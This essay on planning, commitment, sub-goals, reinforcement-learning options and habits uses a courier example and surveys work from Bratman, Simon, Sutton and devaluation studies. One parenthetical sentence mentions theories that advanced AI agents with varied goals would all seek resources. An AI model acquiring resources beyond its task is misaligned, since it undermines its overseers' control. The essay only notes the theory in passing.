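Niko Kolodny and Sergio Tenenbaum have argued, in different ways, that no distinct norms govern how intentions should persist over time. In the simplest version of this view, a person has only the reasons that apply to her at each moment. A past decision matters only if it has changed those reasons, for instance because others are relying on it or because abandoning it would waste work she has done.

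On this view, the courier at noon should go to the south bank, which is better by 2, unless her customers' expectations or the trouble of replanning make up the difference. The view also explains why most shuffling is foolish. If two routes are equally good and each change of route wastes five minutes, the lost time is already a reason not to change.

Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight, is a harder case. When two options cannot be compared, making one slightly better or worse need not make it better or worse than the other. Suppose he leaves, changes his mind, and returns to find that his mother no longer trusts him. Even without her trust, living with her may still not be worse than fighting. He had adequate reason for each move, and if only the reasons at each moment count, he did nothing wrong, even though he is worse off than if he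 had never left.

Tenenbaum can criticise the young man without appealing to a special norm for intentions. Bratman quotes Tenenbaum's remark that a norm can be "synchronic" without being a norm for a single instant. A person can fail to pursue his ends adequately over a stretch of time without failing at any particular moment. In Schwenkler's example of a wasted morning, no single cup of coffee ruined the morning. Bratman agrees that such failures are possible, but he thinks that the relevant stretches are normally short, because most plans have stages, and that a stretch ends once the person reopens the question. The young man reopened it, so Bratman thinks he still needs to explain what connects the young man's earlier decision with his later one.

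There may be a simpler argument for keeping the plan in this case. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* allows that a two-tier argument can work when a person's underlying desires leave open how he should rank his options. The young man can then see, at every stage, that a habit of sticking to one permissible ranking will protect him from results that are worse on every permissible ranking. The habit's results give him a reason to be stable without any appeal to self-governance.

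In a review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram doubts that people care about self-governance as much as Bratman's argument requires. Many readers of romances and thrillers seem to long to be swept away by passion or events. People have children and take jobs that give others control over their time, and they use their phones to rearrange their plans from minute to minute. Bratman says at one point that he is discussing only people who do care about governing themselves.

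If so, the bootstrapping problem is less troublesome, because a decision gains weight only from something the person already values. But it may still arise for someone who can't give up a bad end. The ruler could make his plans coherent by dropping his aim of staying in power. If he can't drop it, he can make them coherent only by intending to kill his rival, so any reason to be coherent seems to become a reason to intend murder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman replies that someone who can't revise an end does not govern himself in that part of his life, so he no longer has this reason to be coherent. The philosopher John Brunero objects that the ruler may not know he is stuck. If he reflects carefully and decides to intend the murder, he appears to be governing himself, so he would again have a reason to intend it.

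Limiting the argument to people who value self-governance also leaves some planners out. Millgram's example is a battalion commander who acts on orders. If he fails to carry out his plans, he seems to make the same mistake as someone who runs her own life badly, yet he may not want to govern himself. Bratman's older argument applies to both of them, since each has limited time to think and other people depend on what each will do. It gives them good reason to have stable habits, but it gives neither of them a reason to keep a plan once another is obviously better.

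## Sub-goals and the division of long tasks

The courier's decision to do the north bank first immediately reduces the number of orders she has to examine. Ten deliveries can be made in 3,628,800 different orders. If five are on each bank and she plans the banks separately, she examines 5! = 120 orders for each, or 240 in all. With twenty parcels in four districts of five, she examines 480 orders within the districts and 24 orders of the districts themselves, for a total of 504. Checking every possible order of the twenty parcels would take 77 years at a billion orders per second.

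Planning the two halves separately makes the route no worse further if the halves do not affect each other. Suppose traffic is steady and she always crosses by the bridge. The northern round ends at the bridge and the southern round starts there, so the best northern round followed by the best southern one is the best of all 120 × 120 = 14,400 orders that do the north first. Reaching the bridge is a good sub-goal because it separates the halves. If she could also cross by the tunnel, the best southern round would depend on where she came out, and she would have to plan each half twice.

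But those 14,400 orders are only 0.4% of the total, and the best route may be among the rest. Suppose one northern address is beside the tunnel. It adds 40 minutes to her northern round, but a return trip from the south bank would take 12. She would save 28 minutes by leaving it until the afternoon, but she never considers this because she has already assigned the address to the morning.

### The two watchmakers

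Dividing a task also protects finished work from interruptions. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. An interruption destroys only the sub-assembly he is working on.

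If the phone rings with probability 0.01 while either man is adding a part, Tempus completes a watch in 44 of every million attempts, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.000044. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but he finishes each without interruption about 90% of the time. Simon concluded that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

This figure is about twice what it should be. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, gives a corrected calculation based on an analysis by Tom Leighton. Adding the *k*th part takes 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must put together the previous *k* − 1 parts. The expected number of steps to assemble *k* parts is therefore

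$$S_k=\frac{1+S_{k-1}}{1-p}=\frac{(1-p)^{-k}-1}{p}$$

With *p* = 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps and Hora 1,174, a ratio of about 1,973. Simon compared the work each man loses per interruption, which is 100 parts for Tempus and 5 for Hora. But Hora usually isn't interrupted, so a typical attempt takes him ten steps rather than five.

The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings, as the same formula shows:

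| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |

Without interruptions, Hora is slightly slower because he has to join his sub-assemblies. Simon used the parable to argue that complex organisms evolve faster when there are stable intermediate forms, but it also applies to thinking. If a customer calls while the courier is working out a route for ten stops in her head, she may forget the whole route. If she has already written down the northern half, she loses at most the southern half.

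The parable assumes that someone has already found a way to divide the watch into parts that hold together. Saltzer notes that the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones, and that a hierarchical design may rule out something the system needs, as the courier's districts ruled out the trip through the tunnel.

### Options and interruption

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced a precise way to represent such pieces of a task, called options, in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. An option has three parts: the set of situations in which the agent may start it, a rule for how to act while it lasts, and the probability that it ends in each situation the agent reaches. The courier's option of driving to the bridge can start anywhere on the north bank. Its rule picks a street at each junction, and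 it ends when she reaches the bridge.

In the simplest arrangement, the agent chooses an option, follows it until it ends and then chooses another. But an agent could also compare its current option with the alternatives at every step. Let *Q*(*s*, *o*) be the value of continuing option *o* in situation *s*, and let *V*(*s*) be the value of choosing again there by the agent's usual method. The interruption rule is to drop the option whenever

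$$Q(s,o)<V(s)$$

Sutton and his co-authors proved that an agent following this rule does at least as well from every situation as one that always finishes its options. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto present the theorem as permission to re-evaluate a commitment at each step.

Suppose the courier is driving to the bridge and sees a queue. Continuing is now worth 6, but if she chose again she would take the ring road, which is worth 7, so switching gains her 1. Every earlier situation that might lead to this one is then worth at least as much as before, because this situation has improved and nothing has got worse. The same holds for each further switch.

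*Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, by Sutton, Singh and colleagues, describes robots that already have a controller for each subtask and need a good way to switch between them. A robot that can interrupt its controllers can do better than any schedule that runs each one to its end. The controllers don't have to be redesigned, so the result is useful to an engineer who inherits parts made by others.

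The theorem assumes, however, that the agent knows both values and can compare them without using any computation. In Tileworld, a cautious agent loses least under this condition. If comparisons take no computation, an agent could do equally well without options, since the best complete strategy needs only single actions.

### Why a cost on deliberation reverses the advice

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, add a cost η, which the agent pays each time it ends an option and has to choose another. Following an option costs nothing extra, because its rule already fixes what to do. The agent should now end an option only if

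$$Q(s,o)+\eta<V(s)$$

If choosing again carries a penalty of 2, the courier should stay in the queue for the bridge, because the ring road is better by only 1. The penalty also favours long options, because an agent that chooses every ten steps loses η/10 per step on average, while one that chooses at every step loses η.

She would gain little from this rule if she had to work out *V*(*s*) at each junction to apply it. The agents in Harb and colleagues' experiments avoid this by learning in advance the probability with which each option should end in each situation, so they only have to look it up when they act. This probability plays much the same role as the filter override in Bratman's architecture.

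Harb and colleagues trained agents on Atari video games. Without the cost, the agents soon ended every option after a single step, so they had no sub-tasks left. With it, they kept to their options for longer, and in Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, they mostly changed option at intersections, where there was a real choice to make. The final scores, for agents trained to count only the immediate cost of each switch, were:

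| Game | No cost | η = 0.01 | η = 0.02 | η = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 535 | 880 | 854 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 4,700 | 5,400 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 395 | 421 | 430 | 363 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 19,805 | 20,100 | 13,490 |

Agents with the middle switching penalty did best in all four games, and those with the highest did worse at Breakout than agents with no penalty. A second set of agents, which also counted the penalties for later switches, had much more erratic scores, including a zero in Hero, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

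Commitment raised scores even in games that do not penalise deliberation. One explanation is that a learning agent has only rough estimates of *Q* and *V*, and without a margin it drops a good option whenever an error makes another look slightly better. Harb and colleagues suggest that η may correct for such errors, which would give an agent with poor estimates a reason to persist even when deliberation is not penalised.

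### Choosing good sub-goals

An agent with limited computation should choose sub-goals that make planning easier without making the plan much worse. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants to go from work to the post office, a trip she rarely makes. She could look for the quickest route, or she could first go to the café where she stops every morning, since she already knows the way there and can easily plan the rest.

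Suppose a walker needs 10 minutes to work out the quickest route and 12 minutes to walk it, while a route past a café takes 3 minutes to work out and 14 minutes to walk. The café route saves her 5 minutes overall, although the walk is longer. If she expected to make the trip every day, she would do better to work out the quickest route once and remember it.

Correa and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing a set of sub-goals *Z*. Let *R*(*s*, *z*) be the value of going from *s* to *z*, which is minus the expected number of steps and minus the expected time spent searching for them. The value of a trip from *s* to a final goal *g* is then

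$$V_Z^g(s)=\max_{z\in Z\cup\{g\}}\big\{R(s,z)+V_Z^g(z)\big\}$$

with a value of zero once the agent reaches *g*. At each stage she heads for whichever sub-goal makes the rest of the journey, including the planning, least costly, or goes straight to *g* if no sub-goal helps. The value of the whole set is its average over the trips she may have to make:

$$V(Z)=\sum_{s,g}p(s,g)\,V_Z^g(s)$$

The best sub-goals depend on how the agent searches. If each junction offers three new streets, an agent that checks every ten-step route must examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. A sub-goal halfway along splits this into two five-step searches, with only 2 × 3⁵ = 486 routes to examine. But a sub-goal slows down an agent that wanders at random until it finds the goal, because the agent might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the sub-goal.

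To test whether people choose sub-goals in this way, Correa and colleagues used maps of eight places. Eight places can be connected into a single network in 11,117 ways, and they picked 30 of these at random from those with enough long journeys. Each person learned one map by making 60 journeys on it, half of them between neighbouring places. The places were arranged in a circle in random positions, and during a journey people saw only the connections from where they were, so they could not look for a path on the screen.

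The 806 people in the analysis then answered questions about ten journeys. For each, they named a place they would visit along the way, and later a place they would set as a sub-goal. Correa and colleagues compared the answers with their own theory and two rivals. One rival divides the map to give the shortest description of all the best routes, and the other is based on clusters of closely connected places. Their own theory, based on the effort of searching, predicted the answers best, provided that the search went over the map repeatedly, going deeper each time.

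A simpler rule did better still: choose places that lie on many of the shortest routes. People may use something like this as a shortcut, since it usually picks the same places as the full theory. But Correa and colleagues think people are unlikely to apply the rule exactly, because they would have to find the shortest routes between all pairs of places. It is not yet known how people recognise these places, or how they recognise the useful details in Ho and colleagues' mazes.

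The evidence also depends on people's reports of their sub-goals. Correa and colleagues checked these reports against earlier journeys on which people had taken one of several equally short routes. The route agreed with the sub-goal the person later named 75.3% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if people had chosen among those routes at random. The difference is statistically reliable but small, perhaps because people made the journeys minutes before they answered the questions.

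### How hard it is to find the best ones

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, proved that calculating the best sub-goals directly, without drawing on psychology, is hard even in simple cases. They studied value iteration, a standard planning method that makes repeated passes over all situations. Each pass updates the value of every situation from the values of those one action away, so information about the goal spreads one step at a time. An option that leads straight to the goal spreads this information further in a single pass.

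Jinnai and colleagues studied how to find the smallest set of options that lets the method finish within a given number of passes. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast way to solve it in general, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. The proof starts from a famous problem called set cover, which is like placing as few depots as possible so that every address is within ten minutes of one. Each possible depot covers some addresses, and the problem is hard because these areas overlap in complicated ways. An option that starts at a given junction likewise helps every situation near that junction, so anyone who could always find the fewest options could also solve the depot problem.

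Even a nearly minimal set of options can be hard to find. Jinnai and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can guarantee much better than including every candidate option when actions have uncertain results. When results are certain, a fast method can find a set that exceeds the minimum size by at most a factor that grows slowly with the size of the problem. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, in simple tests on small problems, this method's options sped up planning nearly as much as the best ones did.

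Yet even this method takes more computation than solving the original task, so an agent with a single trip to make should plan the trip directly. Looking for good sub-goals makes sense if the agent can use them many times, though Jinnai and colleagues proved that finding the best set for a range of tasks is NP-hard too. These results concern the worst case and the exact optimum, so they don't count against an agent that picks a bridge as a sub-goal because it is known to be a good place to cross.

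A manager can also search for sub-goals on someone else's behalf. Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting*, computed a sub-goal for players of a farming game, who had 20 rounds to bring five measures close to zero. One measure, crowding, grew by half each round if left alone, so a value of 10 would reach 577 after ten rounds. A player who looks only one round ahead will give it too little attention. To find one good sub-goal, Singhi and colleagues tested 1,000 candidates in each of ten iterations, for each of the ten pairs of measures and on 30 simulated players, which comes to about three million simulated games.

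The sub-goal they found was to get crowding almost to zero and one other measure close to 4. It raised the average score from 0.069 to 0.696 for simulated players who look one round ahead. The benefit was much less clear in an experiment with 302 people. Those with the sub-goal scored 1.33 on average and those without it 1.23, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with the sub-goal did use about 40% fewer resources, and 43% of them finished with a positive score, compared with 32% of the others. Players saw the final targets only after reaching the sub-goal, so anyone who never reached it spent the whole game on an intermediate aim.

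People may gain more from learning a general way to divide tasks. In *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021) split planning into choosing a destination by its own value and then finding a path to it. This greatly reduced the computation a program needed to discover good planning strategies. People who were taught these strategies performed better on tasks that required planning up to eight steps ahead. The method suits these tasks because value varies most among the destinations. It would work less well if the destinations were about equally good and the dangers lay along the way.

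### Standing sub-goals

Some sub-goals are useful for so many tasks that it makes sense to always keep them. The courier keeps her tank at least a quarter full, some cash in her pocket and half an hour free before lunch. None of these matters to her for its own sake, and on most days she could do without at least one.

She could instead work out each morning how much fuel she will need. Suppose this takes her four minutes. If she refuels whenever the gauge falls below a quarter, she only has to glance at it, but she makes one unnecessary ten-minute stop every ten days. Over 100 days, the daily calculation takes 400 minutes and the unnecessary stops take 100. Even if she first spent an hour choosing the level, she would still save about 240 minutes.

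Standing sub-goals also help with tasks she has not thought of. A customer may ask for an urgent delivery across the county, or she may have to pay to park. An unbounded optimiser would weigh every such possibility by its probability and calculate the value of each extra litre of fuel. She cannot list all these possibilities, but she knows from experience that fuel, money and time are useful for most of them. In Correa and colleagues' terms, these reserves are worth having on average over the tasks she may face, even if they are useless for today's task.

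A planner who leaves details open has a particular need for reserves. If the courier hasn't yet decided how to get across the river after lunch, she needs enough time for the slower crossing and enough money for the toll. Otherwise she may find, when she comes to fill in her plan, that only one option is left. (Some theories of advanced AI predict that agents with very different final goals would all seek resources for a similar reason.)

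The level at which she refills still matters. If she never lets the tank fall below three quarters, she will stop for fuel far more often than she needs to. As with an aspiration level, she can set it roughly and adjust it after running short or stopping too often. She is likely to notice a level that is too low sooner than one that is too high, because an empty tank leaves her stranded while each needless stop wastes only a few minutes. Her reserves may therefore increase over time.

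### One action for two purposes

An existing sub-goal can also provide a quick answer to a new problem. Suppose the courier already intends to stop for fuel at noon, and then remembers that she needs milk. The filling station sells milk, and buying it there takes two extra minutes, so she decides to do that without comparing all the shops on her route. In 1991 Pollack used the term "overloading" for making an already intended action serve a new aim as well.

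In Bratman's theory, plans save thought by ruling options out, whereas in overloading the plan saves thought by suggesting an option to adopt. Overloading is a form of satisficing, and often a good one, because the agent is already making most of the effort the option requires. If driving to a supermarket would take 12 minutes and save her the equivalent of 3 minutes, she loses nothing by failing to consider it. But she may also miss a shop next door to her next delivery that sells better milk for less.

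A more serious drawback appears when plans change. If a colleague lends the courier a van with a full tank, she no longer needs to stop for fuel. But if she drops the stop for that reason, she will come home without milk. An overloaded action serves two purposes, so the agent has to remember both when she reconsiders it. Each purpose she adds to a stop also makes the stop harder to move.

### When sub-goals go wrong

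The same forgetting can lead someone to keep a sub-goal after its purpose has gone. The courier tries to be over the river by nine because the bridge used to jam soon afterwards. If the city opens a second bridge, she no longer has a reason to hurry, but she may go on skipping breakfast for months. She saved effort by remembering only "over by nine" and not the reasoning, so news of the second bridge doesn't prompt her to rethink her mornings. Cohen and Levesque's relativised commitments would help only if she also remembered the reason.

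A penalty for switching can make the problem worse. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) describes agents that learned to steer a ball past obstacles to a target, which moved after 250 attempts. Agents with a fixed switching penalty like Harb and colleagues' reached the new target in only 18% of their next ten attempts, and agents whose penalty depended on how long an option had lasted reached it in 15%.

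Ammoura and colleagues' own method ties the switching cost to how much better the current option is than the best alternative, so it falls to zero as soon as another option looks at least as good. Agents using this method succeeded in 52% of the ten attempts. All three kinds of agent eventually recovered, and results varied widely between the ten runs of each. Ammoura and colleagues left agents with no switching cost out of this test, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the cost and how much from having to learn the way to a new target.

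Their method partly defeats the purpose of the cost, which applies only when the agent leaves an option that is clearly the best. An agent with accurate values would never do this, so the cost mainly protects the agent from its own errors. Once another option looks better by any amount, the agent can switch without the cost, as Sutton, Precup and Singh advised. This is sensible if choosing again takes no time. Otherwise, the agent will sometimes lose more from the time spent choosing than it gains from the choice.

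A sub-goal can also displace the goal it served even when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose the courier's employer wants parcels to reach customers and asks her to attempt as many deliveries as she can. If she rings once and leaves, each attempt takes three minutes and succeeds half the time. If she waits, each takes four minutes and succeeds 90% of the time. In an hour, she can make 20 attempts and deliver 10 parcels, or make 15 attempts and deliver 13 or 14. Maximising attempts therefore reduces the number of parcels she delivers. Building up reserves can displace a goal in the same way, as when someone works so many extra shifts to save for a holiday that they never have a free week to take it.

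Limited agents cannot avoid this risk entirely, because a sub-goal saves effort only if they can pursue it without thinking about the final goal at every step. But they can choose when to check whether the sub-goal still serves the final goal. The courier has to stop at the bridge anyway to plan her southern round, and she needs only a moment there to consider whether crossing early is still worth a missed breakfast.

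## Habits and standing policies

A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers without the person working out its consequences again. To an observer, it can look just like carrying out a plan. The courier who keeps skipping breakfast after the second bridge opens may still have the sub-goal of crossing by nine, or she may be used to leaving early and have no goal in mind.

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by changing the value of the outcome. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the original devaluation test, which comes from Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson's work with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it sick after eating them, and returns the rat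 to the lever. The lever now delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn from pressing it that the food has lost its appeal. After moderate training, rats press less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the food. After long training, they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food, so their pressing counts as a habit.

### Skills, policies and slips

A skill explains how someone manages to do something, while a habit explains why she did it on a particular occasion. The courier's skill at reversing lets her get into a tight loading bay, but it doesn't explain why she always picks the bay on the left. Douskos draws this distinction in *Habit and Intention* (2017), then separates habits from what Bratman (1989) called personal policies. A personal policy, here called a standing policy, is an intention to act in a certain way whenever a type of situation arises, such as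 buckling one's seat belt when driving. It covers one type of situation, whereas a complete strategy covers all of them.

Because a standing policy is an intention, a person can reason from it. If the courier's policy is never to leave parcels on doorsteps, she can work out that she needs time for second visits and shouldn't promise to finish by four. She can't reason from a habit she doesn't know she has. Douskos's example is Sam, who always shaves his right cheek first but may never have noticed it. Sam also still puts sugar in his tea from habit, though he has decided to give it up for his health.

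The philosopher Randolph Clarke has nevertheless suggested that habits work through policies. On his view, Sam has a policy of shaving on workdays, and after breakfast that policy automatically produces an intention to shave. Douskos objects that this can't explain slips. A driver sets off to visit a friend, stops paying attention, and takes the familiar road to work, even though she knows it is closed for repairs. An intention is supposed to fit a person's beliefs and other intentions, but whatever made the driver turn towards work fits neither.

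Clarke could reply that people sometimes have intentions that conflict. Douskos answers that such conflicts come from false beliefs or bad reasoning, whereas the driver failed to think. It isn't obvious that this difference shows she had no intention. Sam's sugar is a clearer counterexample, because it is hard to see how he could have a policy he has considered and rejected.

Policies and habits start differently. In *Habitual agency*, Owens (2017) describes a person who adopts a policy of running every lunchtime for reasons that favour the whole pattern, such as the benefits of regular exercise. But someone can get into the habit of a daily walk by going out on Monday for the sunshine, on Tuesday to take his mind off work and on Wednesday to escape a family row. If the runner learns that running is likely to give him a seizure, his policy has lost its point and he should reconsider it. The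 walker's habit never depended on one lasting reason, so it can continue when all the original reasons have gone.

### Stored values and forward search

Reinforcement learning offers an explanation of why a response might outlast its purpose. An agent can choose between actions by looking up a stored value for each, based on how well the action has worked out before (a model-free method), or by using a model of the world to work out where each action would now lead (a model-based method). According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, stored values take little computation to use but adjust only through experience, while searching ahead with a model takes a lot of computation but can respond at once to a change in the world.

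Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the stored value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. Suppose the agent takes the action, receives a reward *r* and arrives in situation *s′*. A standard rule for updating the stored value, with no discount for delay, is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between how good things now look and how good the agent expected them to be. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the error the agent corrects each time.

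For example, the courier has crossed the river by the bridge for years. At the depot, her stored values are 10 for the river road and 7 for the ring road. At the junction by the river, they are 10 for the bridge and 4 for the tunnel. One morning she hears on the radio that the bridge has closed for the month. If she searches ahead, she sees that the river road now leads only to the tunnel, worth 4, and takes the ring road. If she relies on stored values, the news makes no difference to them. With α at 0.5, and a wasted trip to the bridge worth 0, her mornings go as follows:

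| Morning | Stored value of river road | Stored value of bridge | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | River road, then tries the bridge | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | River road, then tries the bridge | 0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | River road, then the tunnel | 4 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 2.5 | Ring road | 7 |

The first wasted trip lowers the value of the bridge but not of the river road. She updates the river road when she reaches the junction, while the bridge still has its old value of 10, so the wasted trip takes another morning to affect her choice at the depot. Over the first three mornings she gets 4, whereas the ring road would have given her 21.

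The well-trained rat is in the same position. It learned the value of pressing while the food was good, and it came to dislike the food somewhere else. Until it presses and gets the food it now dislikes, it has no experience that would lower the stored value of pressing.

### Which method is in control

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that people and animals use whichever of the two methods is more reliable. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) explains that forward search is unreliable because the calculation is difficult, and stored values are unreliable because they take a long time to learn. Stored values improve with experience.

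Suppose the value of a trip varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4. The courier's stored value, the average of *n* trips, is then typically off by 4/√*n*, which is 2 after four trips and 1 after 16. If her estimate from searching ahead is typically off by 1.5, the stored value becomes more reliable after eight trips. After years of trips she relies on it almost completely, so she is slow to respond when the bridge closes. This would explain why long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation.

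Reliability isn't all that matters, because searching ahead also takes time. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), Mehdi Keramati and colleagues proposed that an agent searches only when the improvement it expects in its decision is worth the delay. This applies the value of computation to the choice between habit and planning. If the courier thinks there is a 5% chance that the bridge is closed, searching ahead will improve her result by 3 in one case out of 20, for an expected gain of 0.15. If the time it takes is worth 0.5 to her, she should follow her habit. She should search once the chance is above one in six. (This assumes she can tell roughly how likely a closure is without much thought, as with a filter override.)

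Keramati and colleagues tested their model on a simulation of the rat experiment. Pressing the lever and then going to the food tray earned a reward of 1, until poison changed the value of the food to −1. They propose that habits form when stored values become accurate enough that search adds too little to be worth the time.

In both accounts, the agent switches abruptly from planning to habit. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) criticises Keramati and colleagues' model for assuming that a search, once begun, has unlimited depth, and proposes a model in which the change is gradual. As stored values become more accurate, the agent gains less from each further step of search, so it plans fewer steps ahead.

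Keramati and colleagues took up a similar idea in 2016, with limited search that ends in habitual values. If *Q*₀ is the stored value, the result of searching *k* steps ahead is

$$Q_k(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\max_{a'}Q_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

where *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to *s′*. Chess programs do much the same when they cut off the game tree. If the courier looks only one step ahead, she imagines reaching the junction, finds the stored value of 10 for the bridge, and still takes the river road. If she looks two steps ahead, she remembers that the bridge is closed. A person can therefore plan her morning and still go wrong through habit, because the mistake lies just beyond the point where she stopped thinking.

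Much of the evidence that people both rely on stored values and search ahead comes from a two-stage task. Each first choice usually leads to one particular second stage and occasionally to another. Suppose a player wins after an unusual transition. If she relies on stored values, she repeats her first choice because it was followed by a win. If she searches ahead, she switches to the other choice, which leads more often to the stage where she won. Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, found that raising dopamine levels made people search ahead more.

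Disrupting part of the brain can have the opposite effect and make people rely more on stored values. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) found this in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* when they disrupted an area at the front right of the brain. Disrupting the matching area on the left reduced forward search only in people with low working memory capacity, which fits the idea that search uses limited mental resources.

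### Trying to create habits in the laboratory

It is less clear whether stored values are the same thing as habits. De Wit and colleagues review three studies that compared people's results on the two-stage task with their sensitivity to devaluation. As expected, people who searched more in the two-stage task adapted better when an outcome lost its value. But the strength of their model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adapted. So either the task measures model-free learning badly, or the devaluation test mainly measures how well people plan.

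Researchers have also found it hard to produce habits in people by making them repeat an action. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a success in 2009 with 31 people who pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips. They then ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that food afterwards, while those with three days kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments, including two close copies of Tricomi's, with 304 people in total.

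| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Press keys for coins, some of which lose their value | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Tricomi's task in New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
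| Tricomi's task in Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

The Bayes factor is how many times better the results fit a model in which training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation than one in which it does. The last three Bayes factors are moderate evidence that training made no difference. The noise experiment gave slight evidence that it did, but the people with the most training in that experiment were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least. In the shock experiment, after the experimenter disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, people cut their responses for that wrist by 74% on average and for the other wrist by only 2%.

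Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days, ranging from 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, though their habit did not predict what they ate in a meeting room. So the situation seems to have triggered the eating, as the definition of a habit requires. Even rats don't always form habits after long training. They tend to stay sensitive to devaluation if they have a choice of responses while learning, as the courier does every morning.

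Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result also found that extra training made no difference. But most participants kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted food after only one day of training, and the researchers concluded that the task produces habits very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many participants still wanted the food. Someone who is full now may want some chocolate later, and pressing a key is less boring than doing nothing.

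To make sure that the outcome really lost its value, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Among the 107 people they analysed, training again had no effect, but this time most people stopped responding for the bad outcome. Those who carried on had often misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies and found that people there were also more likely to keep pressing if the devaluation had worked less well for them. The devaluation test is therefore reliable only to the extent that the devaluation works, and someone who keeps pressing may be following a plan that the experimenter hasn't thought of.

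An alternative test reverses the effect of the response, so that pressing prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test has the same trouble detecting habits in people.

Habits are easier to observe under time pressure. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave the habitual response when they had to answer very quickly, and the correct one when they had longer to prepare. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) reports a study in which people had 600 milliseconds to respond. Models in which the habit grew stronger with repetition fitted their choices better than models without this assumption. At least half of the participants also seemed to adjust the habit's influence according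 to whether it helped or hindered them.

People probably do form habits through repetition, but they can usually override them if they have a moment to think. The courier's three bad mornings are therefore more likely if she is late and has a customer on the phone than if she is calm and has just heard the news.

### Habits inside a plan

Experiments on habits usually set a habit against what the person wants, because otherwise the experimenter couldn't tell which one caused the action. Outside the laboratory, habits and wants mostly agree. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019), by Bernard Balleine and Amir Dezfouli, argues that habits and goal-directed actions work together, with habits at the lower levels of a hierarchy, rather than competing as is commonly thought.

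*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* uses the example of making tea. For a regular tea drinker, putting the bag in the pot, adding the water and pouring the tea have become a single unit. She decides whether to make tea, and once she has started, each step leads to the next without further thought. This unit is much like an option in reinforcement learning, except that she acquired it through repetition and may never have chosen its parts as a set.

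Habit helps to explain how such sketchy plans can be enough. The courier's plan for the morning includes delivering to number 12, but not checking the mirror, pulling in, finding the parcel or locking the van. If each delivery involved 20 such steps and she thought about each for three seconds, ten deliveries would take ten minutes of thought. Because she does these things from habit, she can use that time to listen to the traffic news and decide where to cross the river.

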